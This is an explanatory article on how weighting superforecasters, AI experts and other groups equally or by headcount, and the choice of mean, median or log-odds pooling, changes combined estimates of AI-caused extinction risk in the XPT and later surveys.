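# Weighting forecaster groups equally or counting every respondent in AI risk estimates

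## The groups, the pooling rules and the two ways of weighting

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, asked several groups to estimate the probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction by 2100. The 88 superforecasters who answered, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, had a median of 0.38%. The 29 AI experts had a median of 3%, about eight times as high. Hadshar, writing with the institute on the Effective Altruism Forum, published the two medians side by side without combining them.

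Anyone who combines these 117 people's estimates into a single number has to decide how much weight to give each group. If every person counts the same, the superforecasters hold 75% of the weight, because three times as many of them took part. If each group counts the same, they hold 50%, and one AI expert counts as much as three superforecasters. Weighting the groups equally therefore moves the estimate toward the AI experts, who were more worried.

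The same choice comes up whenever a survey mixes groups that differ in size and outlook. Here, a "camp" is a group of respondents whom the analyst treats as a unit because they share a background or were recruited in the same way.

### The tournament

The figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, made up of 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams's post on biological risk for the institute gives the same totals as the institute's full report. Hadshar's post swaps the numbers of superforecasters and experts.

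*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) defines superforecasters as people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in at least one year of a 2010s tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The definition also includes later top performers on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The XPT used nearly the same definition, and the institute recruited its superforecasters together with Good Judgment Inc., the company that keeps the list. These people earned the label with forecasts over a year or two, on topics such as foreign elections, the price of gold or the chance of protests, and not on questions about 2100.

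The institute recruited the experts more loosely, by writing to academic labs, companies and think tanks and asking its professional contacts to pass the invitation on. Ezra Karger, its research director, described the process in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). About 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. The final 80 were 32 AI experts, 15 generalists who study existential risk as a whole, 12 experts on biological risk, 12 on nuclear risk and 9 on climate.

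Karger explained that the institute wanted the number of experts in each field to be roughly proportional to the number of questions about it. AI had more questions than climate, so it got more experts. The number of AI experts, 32, therefore depends partly on how many AI questions were asked, which matters for any proposal to weight groups by size. Karger also called the experts a convenience sample, meaning that they were people willing to spend four months on the project and were not claimed to represent their fields. They differed from the superforecasters in more than subject knowledge. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which existential risk is a prominent concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

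Participants went through four stages. They first forecast alone, before seeing anyone else's numbers, and then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the institute merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team looked at other teams' forecasts. At every stage participants could revise their numbers and were asked to explain them. The published medians come from the end of this process, so the 117 forecasts behind them are not independent.

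Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. If the two sides had converged, the choice of weights would hardly affect the estimate.

For short-range questions, the institute held funds in escrow and promised bonuses in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. Since a bonus payable in 2100 would motivate nobody, participants answered the long-range questions without payment, then predicted what superforecasters and experts would answer. The institute rewarded the closest predictions, a method known as reciprocal scoring, and Hadshar adds that there were prizes for good written rationales. The 0.38% and the 3% are the unpaid answers, so Hadshar's description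 of the XPT forecasts as incentivized applies to them only indirectly.

The XPT forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, and AI has changed a great deal since. The closest recent figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from a panel survey in May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid. These figures do not replace the XPT's 0.38% and 3%, which are for extinction, because the survey defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. That is far less severe than extinction, which the XPT defined as a population below 5,000. For a catastrophe of the lesser size, the XPT's AI experts had a median of 12% and its superforecasters 2.13%, with no condition about the speed of progress.

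### Three pooling rules

A pooling rule is a formula that turns many probabilities into one. The answers of N people are p₁, …, p_N, and their weights, which add up to 1, are w₁, …, w_N. Three rules are relevant here.

The mean multiplies each answer by its weight and adds up the results:

mean = Σ wᵢ pᵢ

The median is the answer at which the running total of the weights, added in order from the lowest answer to the highest, passes one half. If the total lands exactly on one half, the median is the midpoint between that answer and the next.

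The log-odds average works on odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1−p), so 20% is odds of 0.25. Take the natural logarithm of each person's odds, average the logarithms, and convert back:

L = Σ wᵢ ln(pᵢ/(1−pᵢ)), pooled probability = 1/(1+e^(−L))

This is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds.

The rules' results differ most when the answers span several orders of magnitude, as answers about extinction do. If one person says 0.1% and another says 10%, the mean is 5.05%, close to half of the larger answer, and the smaller one barely affects it. The log-odds average is 1.04%, because on that scale the step from 0.1% to 1% is about as long as the step from 1% to 10%.

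A few high answers can dominate the mean. The log-odds average has no finite value if anyone answers exactly zero, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and seven XPT participants did give zero for AI extinction. The analyst then has to drop those people or replace their zeros with some small number, and the choice of number changes the result. The median avoids both problems. Someone far above it can go from 20% to 90% without changing it, but it also ignores how far away the other answers lie. It is awkward for questions with several options whose probabilities must sum to 100%, because the medians of the options may not. Murphy and colleagues, who otherwise report medians, use means for such questions.

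The pooling rule alone can change an estimate threefold. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers in a 2023 survey answered a question about AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. With each respondent counted once, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Anyone who compares a headcount median with an equal-camp mean is therefore mostly measuring the gap between medians and means, so a fair test of the weights has to use the same rule for both. The institute's own XPT figures are medians.

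### Headcount and equal-camp weighting

Headcount weighting gives every respondent the same weight:

wᵢ = 1/N

If every respondent counts equally, a group with n_k of the N respondents gets n_k/N of the total weight. Taking the median of all the answers weights groups this way by default. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a follow-up on the 38 XPT questions with known outcomes, evaluates a pooled median of this kind.

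Equal-camp weighting gives every camp the same total and splits it evenly among the members. With K camps, each member of camp k gets

wᵢ = 1/(K·n_k)

The 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts form two groups, so K is 2. When the groups are weighted equally, each superforecaster has a weight of 1/176, or 0.57%, and each AI expert has 1/58, or 1.72%. Under headcount weighting, each respondent has 1/117, or 0.85%.

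When all camps are the same size, the two formulas give identical weights. If all 80 XPT experts form one camp and the 89 superforecasters form the other, headcount weighting gives the superforecasters 53%, compared with 50% under equal weighting, so the choice hardly matters. The two weightings conflict only when the analyst sets aside the nuclear, climate, biological and general experts and keeps the AI experts. There are good reasons to do that for a question about AI, but it is a decision about the partition (how respondents are divided into camps), which comes before any decision about weights.

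Equal-camp weighting depends on how respondents are divided into camps. If each expert field becomes its own camp, K rises to 6 and the superforecasters' share of the total weight falls from a half to a sixth. The nine climate experts also get a sixth, so each of them counts almost ten times as much as a superforecaster. Under headcount weighting, the division does not affect the result as long as the same people stay in the pool.

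Murphy and colleagues used a form of equal-camp weighting among the experts on their panel. The 339 experts were 119 people in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. If every expert counted equally, the policy experts would hold 35% of the weight and the economists 20%. The researchers aimed to give each category a quarter of the weight. They also adjusted for age, gender, ties to effective altruism and other traits so that the respondents resembled the people originally invited. They did this by raking, a standard method in opinion polling that adjusts the weights repeatedly until the sample matches its target on every trait. Together, these adjustments made no substantial difference to the results, which is unsurprising because the four categories gave similar forecasts to begin with. The researchers reported the forecasts of the panel's 60 superforecasters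 separately instead of including them in the expert figure.

### Two versions of "equal"

There are two ways to give camps an equal say. One is to reweight the individuals, as in the formula above, and then pool everybody at once, which requires every individual answer. The other is to reduce each camp to a single number, the camp summary, and then average the summaries, which a reader can do with only the published medians.

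For the mean the two routes lead to the same place. The average of K camp means is

(1/K) Σ_k [(1/n_k) Σ pᵢ] = Σ pᵢ/(K·n_k)

where the inner sum on the left runs over the members of camp k. The right-hand side is exactly the reweighted mean. The same holds for the log-odds average, with ln(pᵢ/(1−pᵢ)) in place of pᵢ, provided the analyst also averages the camp summaries in log-odds. Both rules are built out of sums, and it makes no difference whether one adds up the camps first or last.

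The routes can give different results for the median because it is not calculated from sums. For example, camp A might have seven people who answer 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 1 and 5%, and camp B three who answer 2, 5 and 20%.

By headcount there are ten answers. The fifth is 0.5% and the sixth is 1%, so the median is 0.75%.

Reweighting gives each member of A 1/14 of the total weight and each member of B 1/6. The six lowest answers, up to and including the 1% answer, all come from A and together carry 6/14 of the weight, or 43%. The next answer, 2% from B, adds 17 percentage points and brings the total past one half, so the reweighted median is 2%.

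Finally, summarize each camp first. The median of A is 0.3% and the median of B is 5%. Their average is 2.65%.

| Pooling rule | Headcount | Equal camps, individuals reweighted | Equal camps, summaries averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.40% | 5.00% | 5.00% |
| Log-odds average | 0.63% | 1.22% | 1.22% |
| Median | 0.75% | 2% | 2.65% |

The reweighted median (2%) differs from the average of the camp medians (2.65%) because they depend on different people. The average depends only on the middle member of each camp. If the middle member of camp B changes from 5% to 10%, the average rises to 5.15%, while the reweighted median stays at 2%. If instead the lowest member of B moves from 2% to 3%, the reweighted median rises to 3% and the average does not change. With two camps, the reweighted median falls roughly where the share of A below it equals the share of B above it. When the camps lie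 far apart, that point is in the region where they overlap, among the most worried members of the calmer camp and the least worried members of the other.

The second route also needs a pooling rule to combine the two camp medians into one number. The mean and median of 0.3% and 5% are both 2.65%, because the median of two numbers is their midpoint. Their log-odds average is 1.24%, less than half as much and also below the reweighted median. With only two camps that are far apart, the choice of pooling rule can matter as much as the choice between weighting by headcount and weighting the camps equally.

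## What each weighting does to the XPT and survey numbers

The effect of the weights is easiest to see in a simplified version of the XPT where everyone gives their group's median answer, so all 88 superforecasters answer 0.38% and all 29 AI experts answer 3%. Real opinions within each group range over many orders of magnitude, but with only two distinct answers, any difference between results comes from the weights or the pooling rule.

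### AI extinction by 2100

With the headcount weights of 75.2% and 24.8%, the mean is

0.752 × 0.38% + 0.248 × 3% = 1.03%

With equal camps it is

0.5 × 0.38% + 0.5 × 3% = 1.69%

The log-odds average takes one more step. A probability of 0.38% has log-odds of −5.569, and 3% has log-odds of −3.476. By headcount the average is

0.752 × (−5.569) + 0.248 × (−3.476) = −5.050

which converts back to 0.64%. With equal camps the average is −4.523, or 1.07%.

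| Pooling rule | Headcount | Equal camps | Equal divided by headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.03% | 1.69% | 1.6 |
| Log-odds average | 0.64% | 1.07% | 1.7 |

The pooling rule affects the estimate here about as much as the weights do. An analyst who takes the mean by headcount gets 1.03%, and one who takes the log-odds average with equally weighted camps gets 1.07%. The two would seem to agree, although they used different weights and different pooling rules.

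The median is less informative in this crude version. It is 0.38% when every respondent counts equally, because three quarters of the weight is on that answer, and 1.69%, the midpoint, when the two camps count equally. With the real answers, the pooled median must lie between 0.38% and 3% whatever the weights, because at least half of each camp answered 3% or less and at least half of each answered 0.38% or more.

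The XPT's medians of 6% and 1% are for extinction from all causes, but the web page *Expert Opinion* gives them as the medians for extinction caused by AI. Repeating the calculation with these figures produces an equal-camp mean of 3.5%, about twice the correct figure, which is a bigger error than using the wrong weights.

### How far a change of weights can move the estimate

The log-odds results follow a short formula. Call the calmer camp A and the more worried camp B, write L_A and L_B for their log-odds, and let w be B's share of the weight. The pooled log-odds are

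L = (1 − w)·L_A + w·L_B = L_A + w·(L_B − L_A)

When B's share changes from w to w′, the first term cancels and what remains is

ΔL = (w′ − w)·(L_B − L_A)

The shift in the pooled log-odds equals the change in a camp's weight times the log-odds gap between the camps. In the XPT, the AI experts' weight rises by 0.252 and the gap is 2.093, so the pooled log-odds rise by 0.528.

Exponentiating both sides shows that the change of weights multiplies the pooled odds by R^(w′ − w), where R is the ratio of B's odds to A's. The AI experts' odds are 8.1 times the superforecasters', so the change multiplies the pooled odds by 8.1^0.252, or 1.70. With more than two camps, the shift in the pooled log-odds is the sum of each camp's change in weight times its log-odds. The same formula gives the shift in the mean if probabilities replace log-odds. The difference between 1.03% and 1.69% is 0.252 × (3% − 0.38%),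 or 0.66 percentage points.

With two camps, switching from headcount to equal weighting changes the pooled odds by less than a factor of √R, where R is the ratio of the two camps' odds, however lopsided the sample. This is because the smaller camp's weight rises to one half from something above zero, so it gains less than one half. For AI extinction by 2100, the limit is a factor of 2.85. With three superforecasters for every AI expert, the change is half the limit on the log scale.

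The formula also shows that equal weighting moves the estimate toward the smaller camp, whether that camp is more or less worried. In the XPT, the smaller camp happened to be the more worried one.

### Other dates and a lesser catastrophe

Hadshar also gives the two camps' medians for extinction by 2030 and by 2050, which can be compared with those for extinction by 2100 and for the lesser catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity. The gap between the camps varies greatly across these questions, but the weights barely change because the camp sizes are nearly constant. For example, 30 AI experts answered about the catastrophe and 29 about extinction.

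| AI-caused event | Superforecasters | AI experts | Log-odds average, headcount | Log-odds average, equal camps | Factor on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.00037% | 0.0014% | 3.8 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 0.073% | 0.18% | 2.5 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 0.64% | 1.07% | 1.7 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 3.35% | 5.17% | 1.6 |

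The choice of weights has the largest relative effect on the 2030 estimates, where the camps differ by a factor of 200. All the 2030 figures are tiny, however, so a reader who cares only about whether the risk exceeds a threshold such as 1% can ignore the difference. For 2100, the weighting determines whether the log-odds average is above or below 1%.

At short range, by contrast, the mean only doubles, from 0.0050% by headcount to 0.010% with equal camps for extinction by 2030. When the calmer camp's estimate is negligible, the mean almost equals the worried camp's estimate times its weight. Doubling that weight therefore doubles the mean, and a wider gap between the camps doesn't increase the ratio. For a catastrophe by 2100, the mean is 4.64% by headcount and 7.07% with equal camps.

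Adding a condition to the question can change the estimate more than changing the weights does. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully replace human labor, or that transform the world to a comparable degree. The median was 1% among 78 superforecasters and 6% among 23 AI experts. Averaging these medians in log-odds gives 1.5% when weighted by headcount and 2.5% when the two groups are weighted equally. The same participants' tournament forecasts, which had no AGI condition, had medians of 0.225% and 2%, and the corresponding averages are 0.36% and 0.67%. Adding the condition therefore multiplies the equal-weight estimate by almost four, while switching from headcount to equal weights multiplies either estimate by less than two.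 Given how far AI has come since 2022, the conditional estimates may now be more useful.

A headcount weight can change by accident, even when nobody's opinion about AI does. In the same survey, ten of the 88 superforecasters and eight of the 29 AI experts are missing from the unconditional comparison, so the AI experts' share of the pool falls from 24.8% to 21.2%.

Selecting people within the camps has an even larger effect. Hadshar reports separate medians for the fifth of each camp that best predicted other participants' answers, the skill that reciprocal scoring rewards. The median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among these 16 superforecasters and 0.24% among the five AI experts. Averaging the two medians in log-odds gives 0.11% when weighted by headcount and 0.15% when the camps are weighted equally. The weighting makes little difference here, and both results are roughly a sixth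 or a seventh of the corresponding figures for the full camps. However, five experts are too few to support a firm conclusion, and Hadshar cautions that superforecasters may have scored well because they already knew one another's views.

### Pooling the individual answers

The institute also published the individual XPT answers, so each weighting can be applied to them directly, without stand-ins. The 163 participants who gave a probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 included superforecasters, AI experts and 46 experts in other fields. Seven participants answered zero, six of them superforecasters.

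Leaving out the zeros and counting the other 156 people equally gives a median of 1.0%, a log-odds average of about 0.4%, and a mean between 3.5% and 8.9%. The exact mean is unknown because the available pooled figures are annual risks, and the average risk over 78 years can't be calculated from an average annual risk.

These numbers are far from the 1.03% and 0.64% of the two-camp calculation by headcount, although both calculations count every person once. The 46 additional experts account for some of the difference. Most of the rest comes from extreme answers, which barely affect the camp medians. One answer in twenty is 37% or higher, and the highest is 92%. Those eight or so people add nearly two percentage points to the mean, more than the entire two-camp mean.

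At the low end, 5% of the answers are about one in a million or lower, and the lowest is one in 100 billion. Under the log-odds average, the lowest answer alone reduces the pooled odds by about 12%, a large effect for one of 156 respondents.

The log-odds average of about 0.4% excludes the seven people who answered zero. If the analyst puts them back and treats each zero as one in a million, the average falls to about 0.3%. Treating each zero as one in 100 billion, to match the lowest positive answer, lowers it to about 0.2%. The way the analyst interprets seven zeros can therefore halve the estimate, a larger change than switching from headcount to equal camps makes in the table for 2100.

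Dropping the zeros also affects the weighting. Under headcount weighting, six fewer superforecasters are counted. Under equal-camp weighting, superforecasters still get half the total weight, but their camp's summary estimate rises because the six lowest answers are gone. The combined estimate goes up either way, and an analyst comparing the two weightings should at least treat the zeros the same way in both.

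### Adding a third camp

The XPT's 15 generalists on existential risk would be an obvious third camp in a question about AI extinction. Their effect on the estimate would depend on their median. To isolate the effect of how forecasters are grouped, suppose their median was 3%, the same as the AI experts'.

If each person counts equally, one third of the weight (44 of 132 people) would then be on 3%, giving a mean of 1.25% and a log-odds average of 0.76%. If the three camps count equally, two thirds of the weight would be on 3%, giving a mean of 2.13% and a log-odds average of 1.52%.

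If the analyst instead put the generalists and the AI experts in one expert camp, the headcount figures would stay the same, but the equal-camp log-odds average would go back to 1.07%. Splitting that group of 44 into camps of 29 and 15 raises the estimate to 1.52%, even though the people and their answers are the same. An analyst who wanted a different number could raise it by subdividing the experts further or lower it by subdividing the superforecasters.

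### Two camps of eleven

The two weightings are the same when the groups are the same size. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues designed their study this way, recruiting 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it for an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree try to work out why. At the start in 2023, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10% and the median concerned participant put it at 25%.

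The mean of the two medians is 12.6% and their log-odds average is 1.8%, so the pooling rule changes the estimate sevenfold here, while the weights make no difference. By the end of the project, the medians were 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned group. The mean had dropped to 10.1%, but the log-odds average had only fallen from 1.8% to 1.7%, because the sceptics' small rise offset much of the concerned group's fall on the log-odds scale.

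Even when the camps are equal in size, the result depends on how people are divided into them. The researchers formed these camps by opinion. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and the 11 concerned participants were all domain experts. Dividing the same 22 people by background gives a camp of nine superforecasters and a camp of 13 experts. If 0.10% still stands in for each sceptic's forecast and 25% for each concerned participant's, and each new camp gets half the weight, the log-odds average falls from 1.8% to 1.2% and the mean falls from 12.6% to 10.6%. Both fall because the superforecasters, all of them sceptics, now have half the weight to themselves, and the two sceptical experts have a share of the other half.

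#### One more recruit

If every sceptic gave a lower answer than every concerned participant, the pooled median would fall in the gap between the two camps, where nobody's answer lies. The sceptics' answers would be the lowest 11 of the 22, so the median would be the midpoint between the highest sceptic's answer and the lowest concerned participant's.

Suppose each group has 11 people, the highest answer from a sceptic is 1%, and the lowest from a concerned participant is 5%. The median is then 3%, halfway between those two answers. If the researchers recruit a twelfth sceptic who answers 1% or less, the median becomes the twelfth of 23 answers, which came from a sceptic, so it drops to 1%. If they instead recruit a twelfth concerned participant who answers 5% or more, the median rises to 5%.

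One recruit out of 23 therefore makes a fivefold difference. The results of the other two rules change much less. If each participant's forecast is replaced by their camp's median, an extra sceptic lowers the log-odds average from 1.8% to 1.6%, and an extra concerned participant raises it to 2.0%. The mean is 12.0% with the extra sceptic and 13.1% with the extra concerned participant.

Equal-camp weighting keeps the median at 3%. The 12 sceptics have a weight of 1/24 each and the 11 concerned participants 1/22 each, so the running total of the weights reaches exactly one half after the last sceptic. But the weighting protects the median only from the effect of recruiting more people to a camp. If one concerned participant changes their answer to 0.5%, more than half of the weight is on low answers and the median becomes one of them.

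Adding one respondent to the XPT moves the median only slightly, because the individual answers overlap heavily and enough of them fall near the middle. In a small panel whose organizers chose people for holding opposite views, the choice of the last person to invite can determine the median.

#### A different question to the same people

The wording of the question also has a large effect on these 22 people's estimates. The researchers defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an irrecoverable collapse, with fewer than a million people or less than $1 trillion a year of world output for at least a million years. When they asked instead for the chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100, the median sceptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 32%. The log-odds average of those answers is 6.4%, between three and four times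 the figure for an existential catastrophe.

Over longer horizons the camps nearly agree. For a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, the median forecast was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned. The mean of the two is 35%, and averaging their log-odds gives 34.8%. Because the gap is small, the choice of averaging rule or weights can make little difference, and adding a hundred more sceptics would lower the estimate by less than five percentage points.

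### Panels that include the public

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey, asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public the same questions, which avoids the problem of differently worded questions. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Counting every respondent equally gives the public 75% of the weight, experts 20% and superforecasters 4%.

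In its May and June 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The pooled figures below assume that turnout was similar to that of the earlier wave.

| Pooling rule | Headcount | Three equal camps | Experts and superforecasters only, headcount | Experts and superforecasters only, equal camps |
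|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 42% | 56% | 63% | 66% |
| Log-odds average | 42% | 56% | 63% | 66% |

The pooling rules give results within half a point of each other, as they usually do for probabilities near the middle of the scale. The choice of weights has a larger effect. Weighting the three camps equally puts the probability of such an event above 50%, while counting every respondent puts it below 50% because the result then mostly reflects the public's opinion.

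Including or leaving out the public affects the estimate more than the choice of weights for experts and superforecasters. That choice changes their combined estimate by about three percentage points, while including the public changes the estimate by 21 points if every respondent counts equally and by 10 if each group does. Leaving the public out gives it a weight of zero, which deserves the same scrutiny as any other weight. Many analysts would still do so for a forecast on a technical matter, and there are fair reasons for that.

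The superforecasters gave the highest answer to this question, the reverse of the XPT, so they pull the combined estimate up here. The event is much smaller than extinction, and someone can consistently think that an AI disaster with 50 deaths is likely and that human extinction is very unlikely.

Equal weighting can make a pool look both more worried and more optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, in a survey wave in April and May 2026, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. With the same turnout as before, 46% of all respondents were positive, but the average of the three groups is 56%, a majority. On the harm question, equal weighting also changes the disaster from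 unlikely to likely. Experts and superforecasters gave higher answers than the public to both questions, but the public outnumbers them, so counting every respondent pulls both results down.

The weights can change how fast opinion seems to be moving. The 2026 wave repeated a question from the panel's first wave, in summer 2025, about how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. Respondents answered on the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies, which puts credit cards at level 7 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among people who answered both times, the mean expected level rose by 0.20 for experts, 0.39 for superforecasters and 0.07 for the public. The pooled rise is 0.11 by headcount, again using the earlier turnout, and twice that, 0.22, when the three groups are weighted equally. Headcount weighting gives superforecasters, whose mean rose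 the most, only 4% of the weight.

On other questions, the choice of weighting makes no difference. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, so any weighted average of the two medians is also 80%.

### One large survey and one small panel

The difference in size is even greater with surveys of AI researchers. The 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, had 2,778 respondents, including the 1,321 whose median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%.

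Combining these researchers with the XPT's 88 superforecasters, whose estimate was 0.38%, gives a log-odds average of 4.3% when weighted by headcount. The superforecasters get 6% of the weight. The 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a gathering of people who work on existential risk, provides another small group for comparison. The median among 59 attendees for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. If they replace the superforecasters in the same calculation, they get 4% of the weight and the average is 5.4%.

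| Small panel added to the 1,321 researchers (5%) | Log-odds average, headcount | Log-odds average, equal camps |
|---|---|---|
| 88 XPT superforecasters (0.38%) | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| 59 summit attendees (25%) | 5.4% | 11.7% |

The two small panels differ by a factor of 66, but under headcount weighting, adding either one to the researcher survey barely changes the result. A pooled median would move even less. If all 88 superforecasters answered below the researchers' median, the combined median would be the 617th-lowest of the 1,321 researchers' answers instead of the 661st, a shift of about three percentile points. Because survey respondents tend to give round numbers, the median could well remain at exactly 5%.

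Equal-camp weighting has the opposite weakness. The estimate is 1.4% with one small panel and 11.7% with the other, so it depends heavily on which 59 or 88 people the analyst weights equally with 1,321 researchers. The superforecasters are also the clearest example of equal weighting lowering an estimate of AI risk, because they are the less worried camp, as they were in the XPT, but here they are also the smaller one.

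Neither row of the table is a proper estimate, because the questions differ. The researchers' question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. The XPT's extinction question covers only AI reducing the population below 5,000, a much narrower event, which alone would make its answers lower. The summit's question includes disempowerment but covers all causes, not just AI, which raises its answers. One attendee put extinction below 10% but still saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The factor of 66 therefore reflects both disagreement about the risks and differences between the questions, and no choice of weights can separate the two. The summit's attendees are also self-selected, and most decided long ago that these risks were worth devoting their careers to.

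Even a single survey of AI researchers contains subgroups that could be treated as camps. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that the people least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk, and that many skilled machine learning researchers had little exposure to the field's core concepts. If most respondents in a survey are unfamiliar with AI safety, splitting the sample by familiarity and weighting the two groups equally will raise the estimate. This may not be the right choice. Familiarity may make people more concerned, but people who are already concerned also have more reason to read about AI safety, in which case splitting by familiarity partly splits the sample by opinion.

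When the general public is one of the camps, the answer format can matter more than anything else. In an experiment connected with the XPT, members of the public who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100. Others saw examples of very unlikely events and answered in the form "1 in X", and their median was 1 in 30 million. If the public is one of three equally weighted camps, switching from the first format to the second divides the pooled odds under the log-odds average by more than 100, even if nobody in the other two camps changes their answer. Under the mean, the same switch lowers the pooled probability by at most 1.7 percentage points.

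## The case for counting every respondent equally

The case for headcount weighting starts from the fact that people make different mistakes, some of which cancel out in an average. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the pooled median of XPT participants was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts on questions with known outcomes. Supporters of headcount weighting add that mistakes cancel best when every answer counts equally, which is a theorem under two assumptions.

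### Independent errors of equal size

Suppose that each answer xᵢ is the true value plus an error. The true value here is the probability that the best use of the available evidence would support. The theorem assumes that the errors are independent of one another and that they all have the same variance, σ², around a mean of zero. For weights that add up to 1,

Var(Σ wᵢxᵢ) = σ² Σ wᵢ²

Σ wᵢ² = 1/N + Σ (wᵢ − 1/N)²

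The last term is zero only if every weight is 1/N. Headcount weighting therefore gives the average with the smallest variance, σ²/N. The xᵢ can be probabilities or log-odds, but the assumption that errors are equally large suits log-odds better, because people who estimate small probabilities tend to be wrong by some factor rather than by a fixed number of percentage points.

With 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts, the headcount average has a variance of σ²/117. Equal-camp weighting gives

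σ² × ¼ × (1/88 + 1/29) = σ²/87

Weighting the camps equally makes the variance 34% higher than counting every respondent equally, the same increase that discarding 30 of the 117 answers would cause. The loss grows as the camps become more unequal in size. With 1,321 AI researchers and 88 superforecasters, equal-camp weighting makes 1,409 answers only as informative as 330 equally weighted ones.

How much precision equal-camp weighting loses depends on how noisy the answers are. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyzes all the positive XPT answers on AI extinction by 2100. The 95th-percentile answer is about 400,000 times the 5th-percentile answer. If the answers follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their standard deviation is about 1.7 orders of magnitude. Under the theorem's assumptions, a headcount average of 117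 such answers would typically be wrong by a factor of 1.4, and an equal-camp average by a factor of 1.5. This difference is small compared with the effect of switching between the two weightings, which changes the pooled odds by a factor of 1.7, so lost precision alone is a weak reason to prefer headcount weighting in the XPT.

The case for headcount weighting depends more heavily on the assumption that everyone's errors are equally large. If some people are more accurate than others, the best weights are proportional to 1/σᵢ², the inverse of each person's error variance. Equal-camp weighting gives an AI expert three times the weight of a superforecaster, which is ideal only if the expert's error variance is a third as large. But it produces an estimate with lower variance than headcount weighting does whenever a superforecaster's error variance is more than 1.8 times an AI expert's. A supporter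 of headcount weighting can fairly ask for evidence of such a difference, and the XPT answers offer little. With zeros excluded, their standard deviation on a logarithmic scale is roughly the same in both camps. However, scatter within a camp measures only the errors its members don't share, and any shared errors violate the assumption of independence.

Whatever the weights, an average can also be less extreme than the combined evidence warrants. Satopää (2017), in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, gives the example of two doctors who each put the probability that a patient is healthy at 0.9, one after seeing only a scan and the other after seeing only a blood test. Someone who had seen both results would be more confident than either doctor, but every kind of average gives 0.9. Similarly, if superforecasters and AI experts had separate reasons for thinking extinction unlikely,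 the best combined estimate could be lower than either group's answer.

According to Satopää, the mean can work well when forecasters rely on very similar information. The XPT came fairly close to this, because participants received the same background material and discussed the questions for months. But these conditions also make independent errors less likely, since people who read the same material can make the same mistakes.

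### No camps to define

Counting every respondent equally avoids having to decide who belongs to which group. The XPT's labels make that division look clearer than it is. About 44% of the experts reported spending more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, as did 11% of the superforecasters. If the expert label is meant to identify people who work on these risks, it includes about 45 people who did not report that much work and leaves out about ten who did.

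The method is also anonymous, meaning that the result depends on the answers and not on who gave them. Suppose a superforecaster who said 0.1% and an AI expert who said 10% trade answers. The 117 answers are the same as before, so any estimate that counts every respondent equally stays the same. If log-odds are averaged with equal weight for each camp, the trade lowers the pooled odds by about 5%, because the low answer now has the AI expert's larger weight.

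Counting every respondent equally also prevents an analyst from changing the result by splitting or merging groups. The analyst can still change it by leaving people out, but readers can usually spot a missing group more easily than a grouping chosen to favor a particular result.

A weighted mean of probabilities can become inconsistent if the weights vary from event to event, as Dietrich and List (2014) point out in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, a review of methods for combining probabilities. Analysts could run into this problem if they redrew the camps for each question and gave each group of experts more weight in its own field. The XPT's full report presents domain experts separately on each question, with AI experts for AI and nuclear experts for nuclear war.

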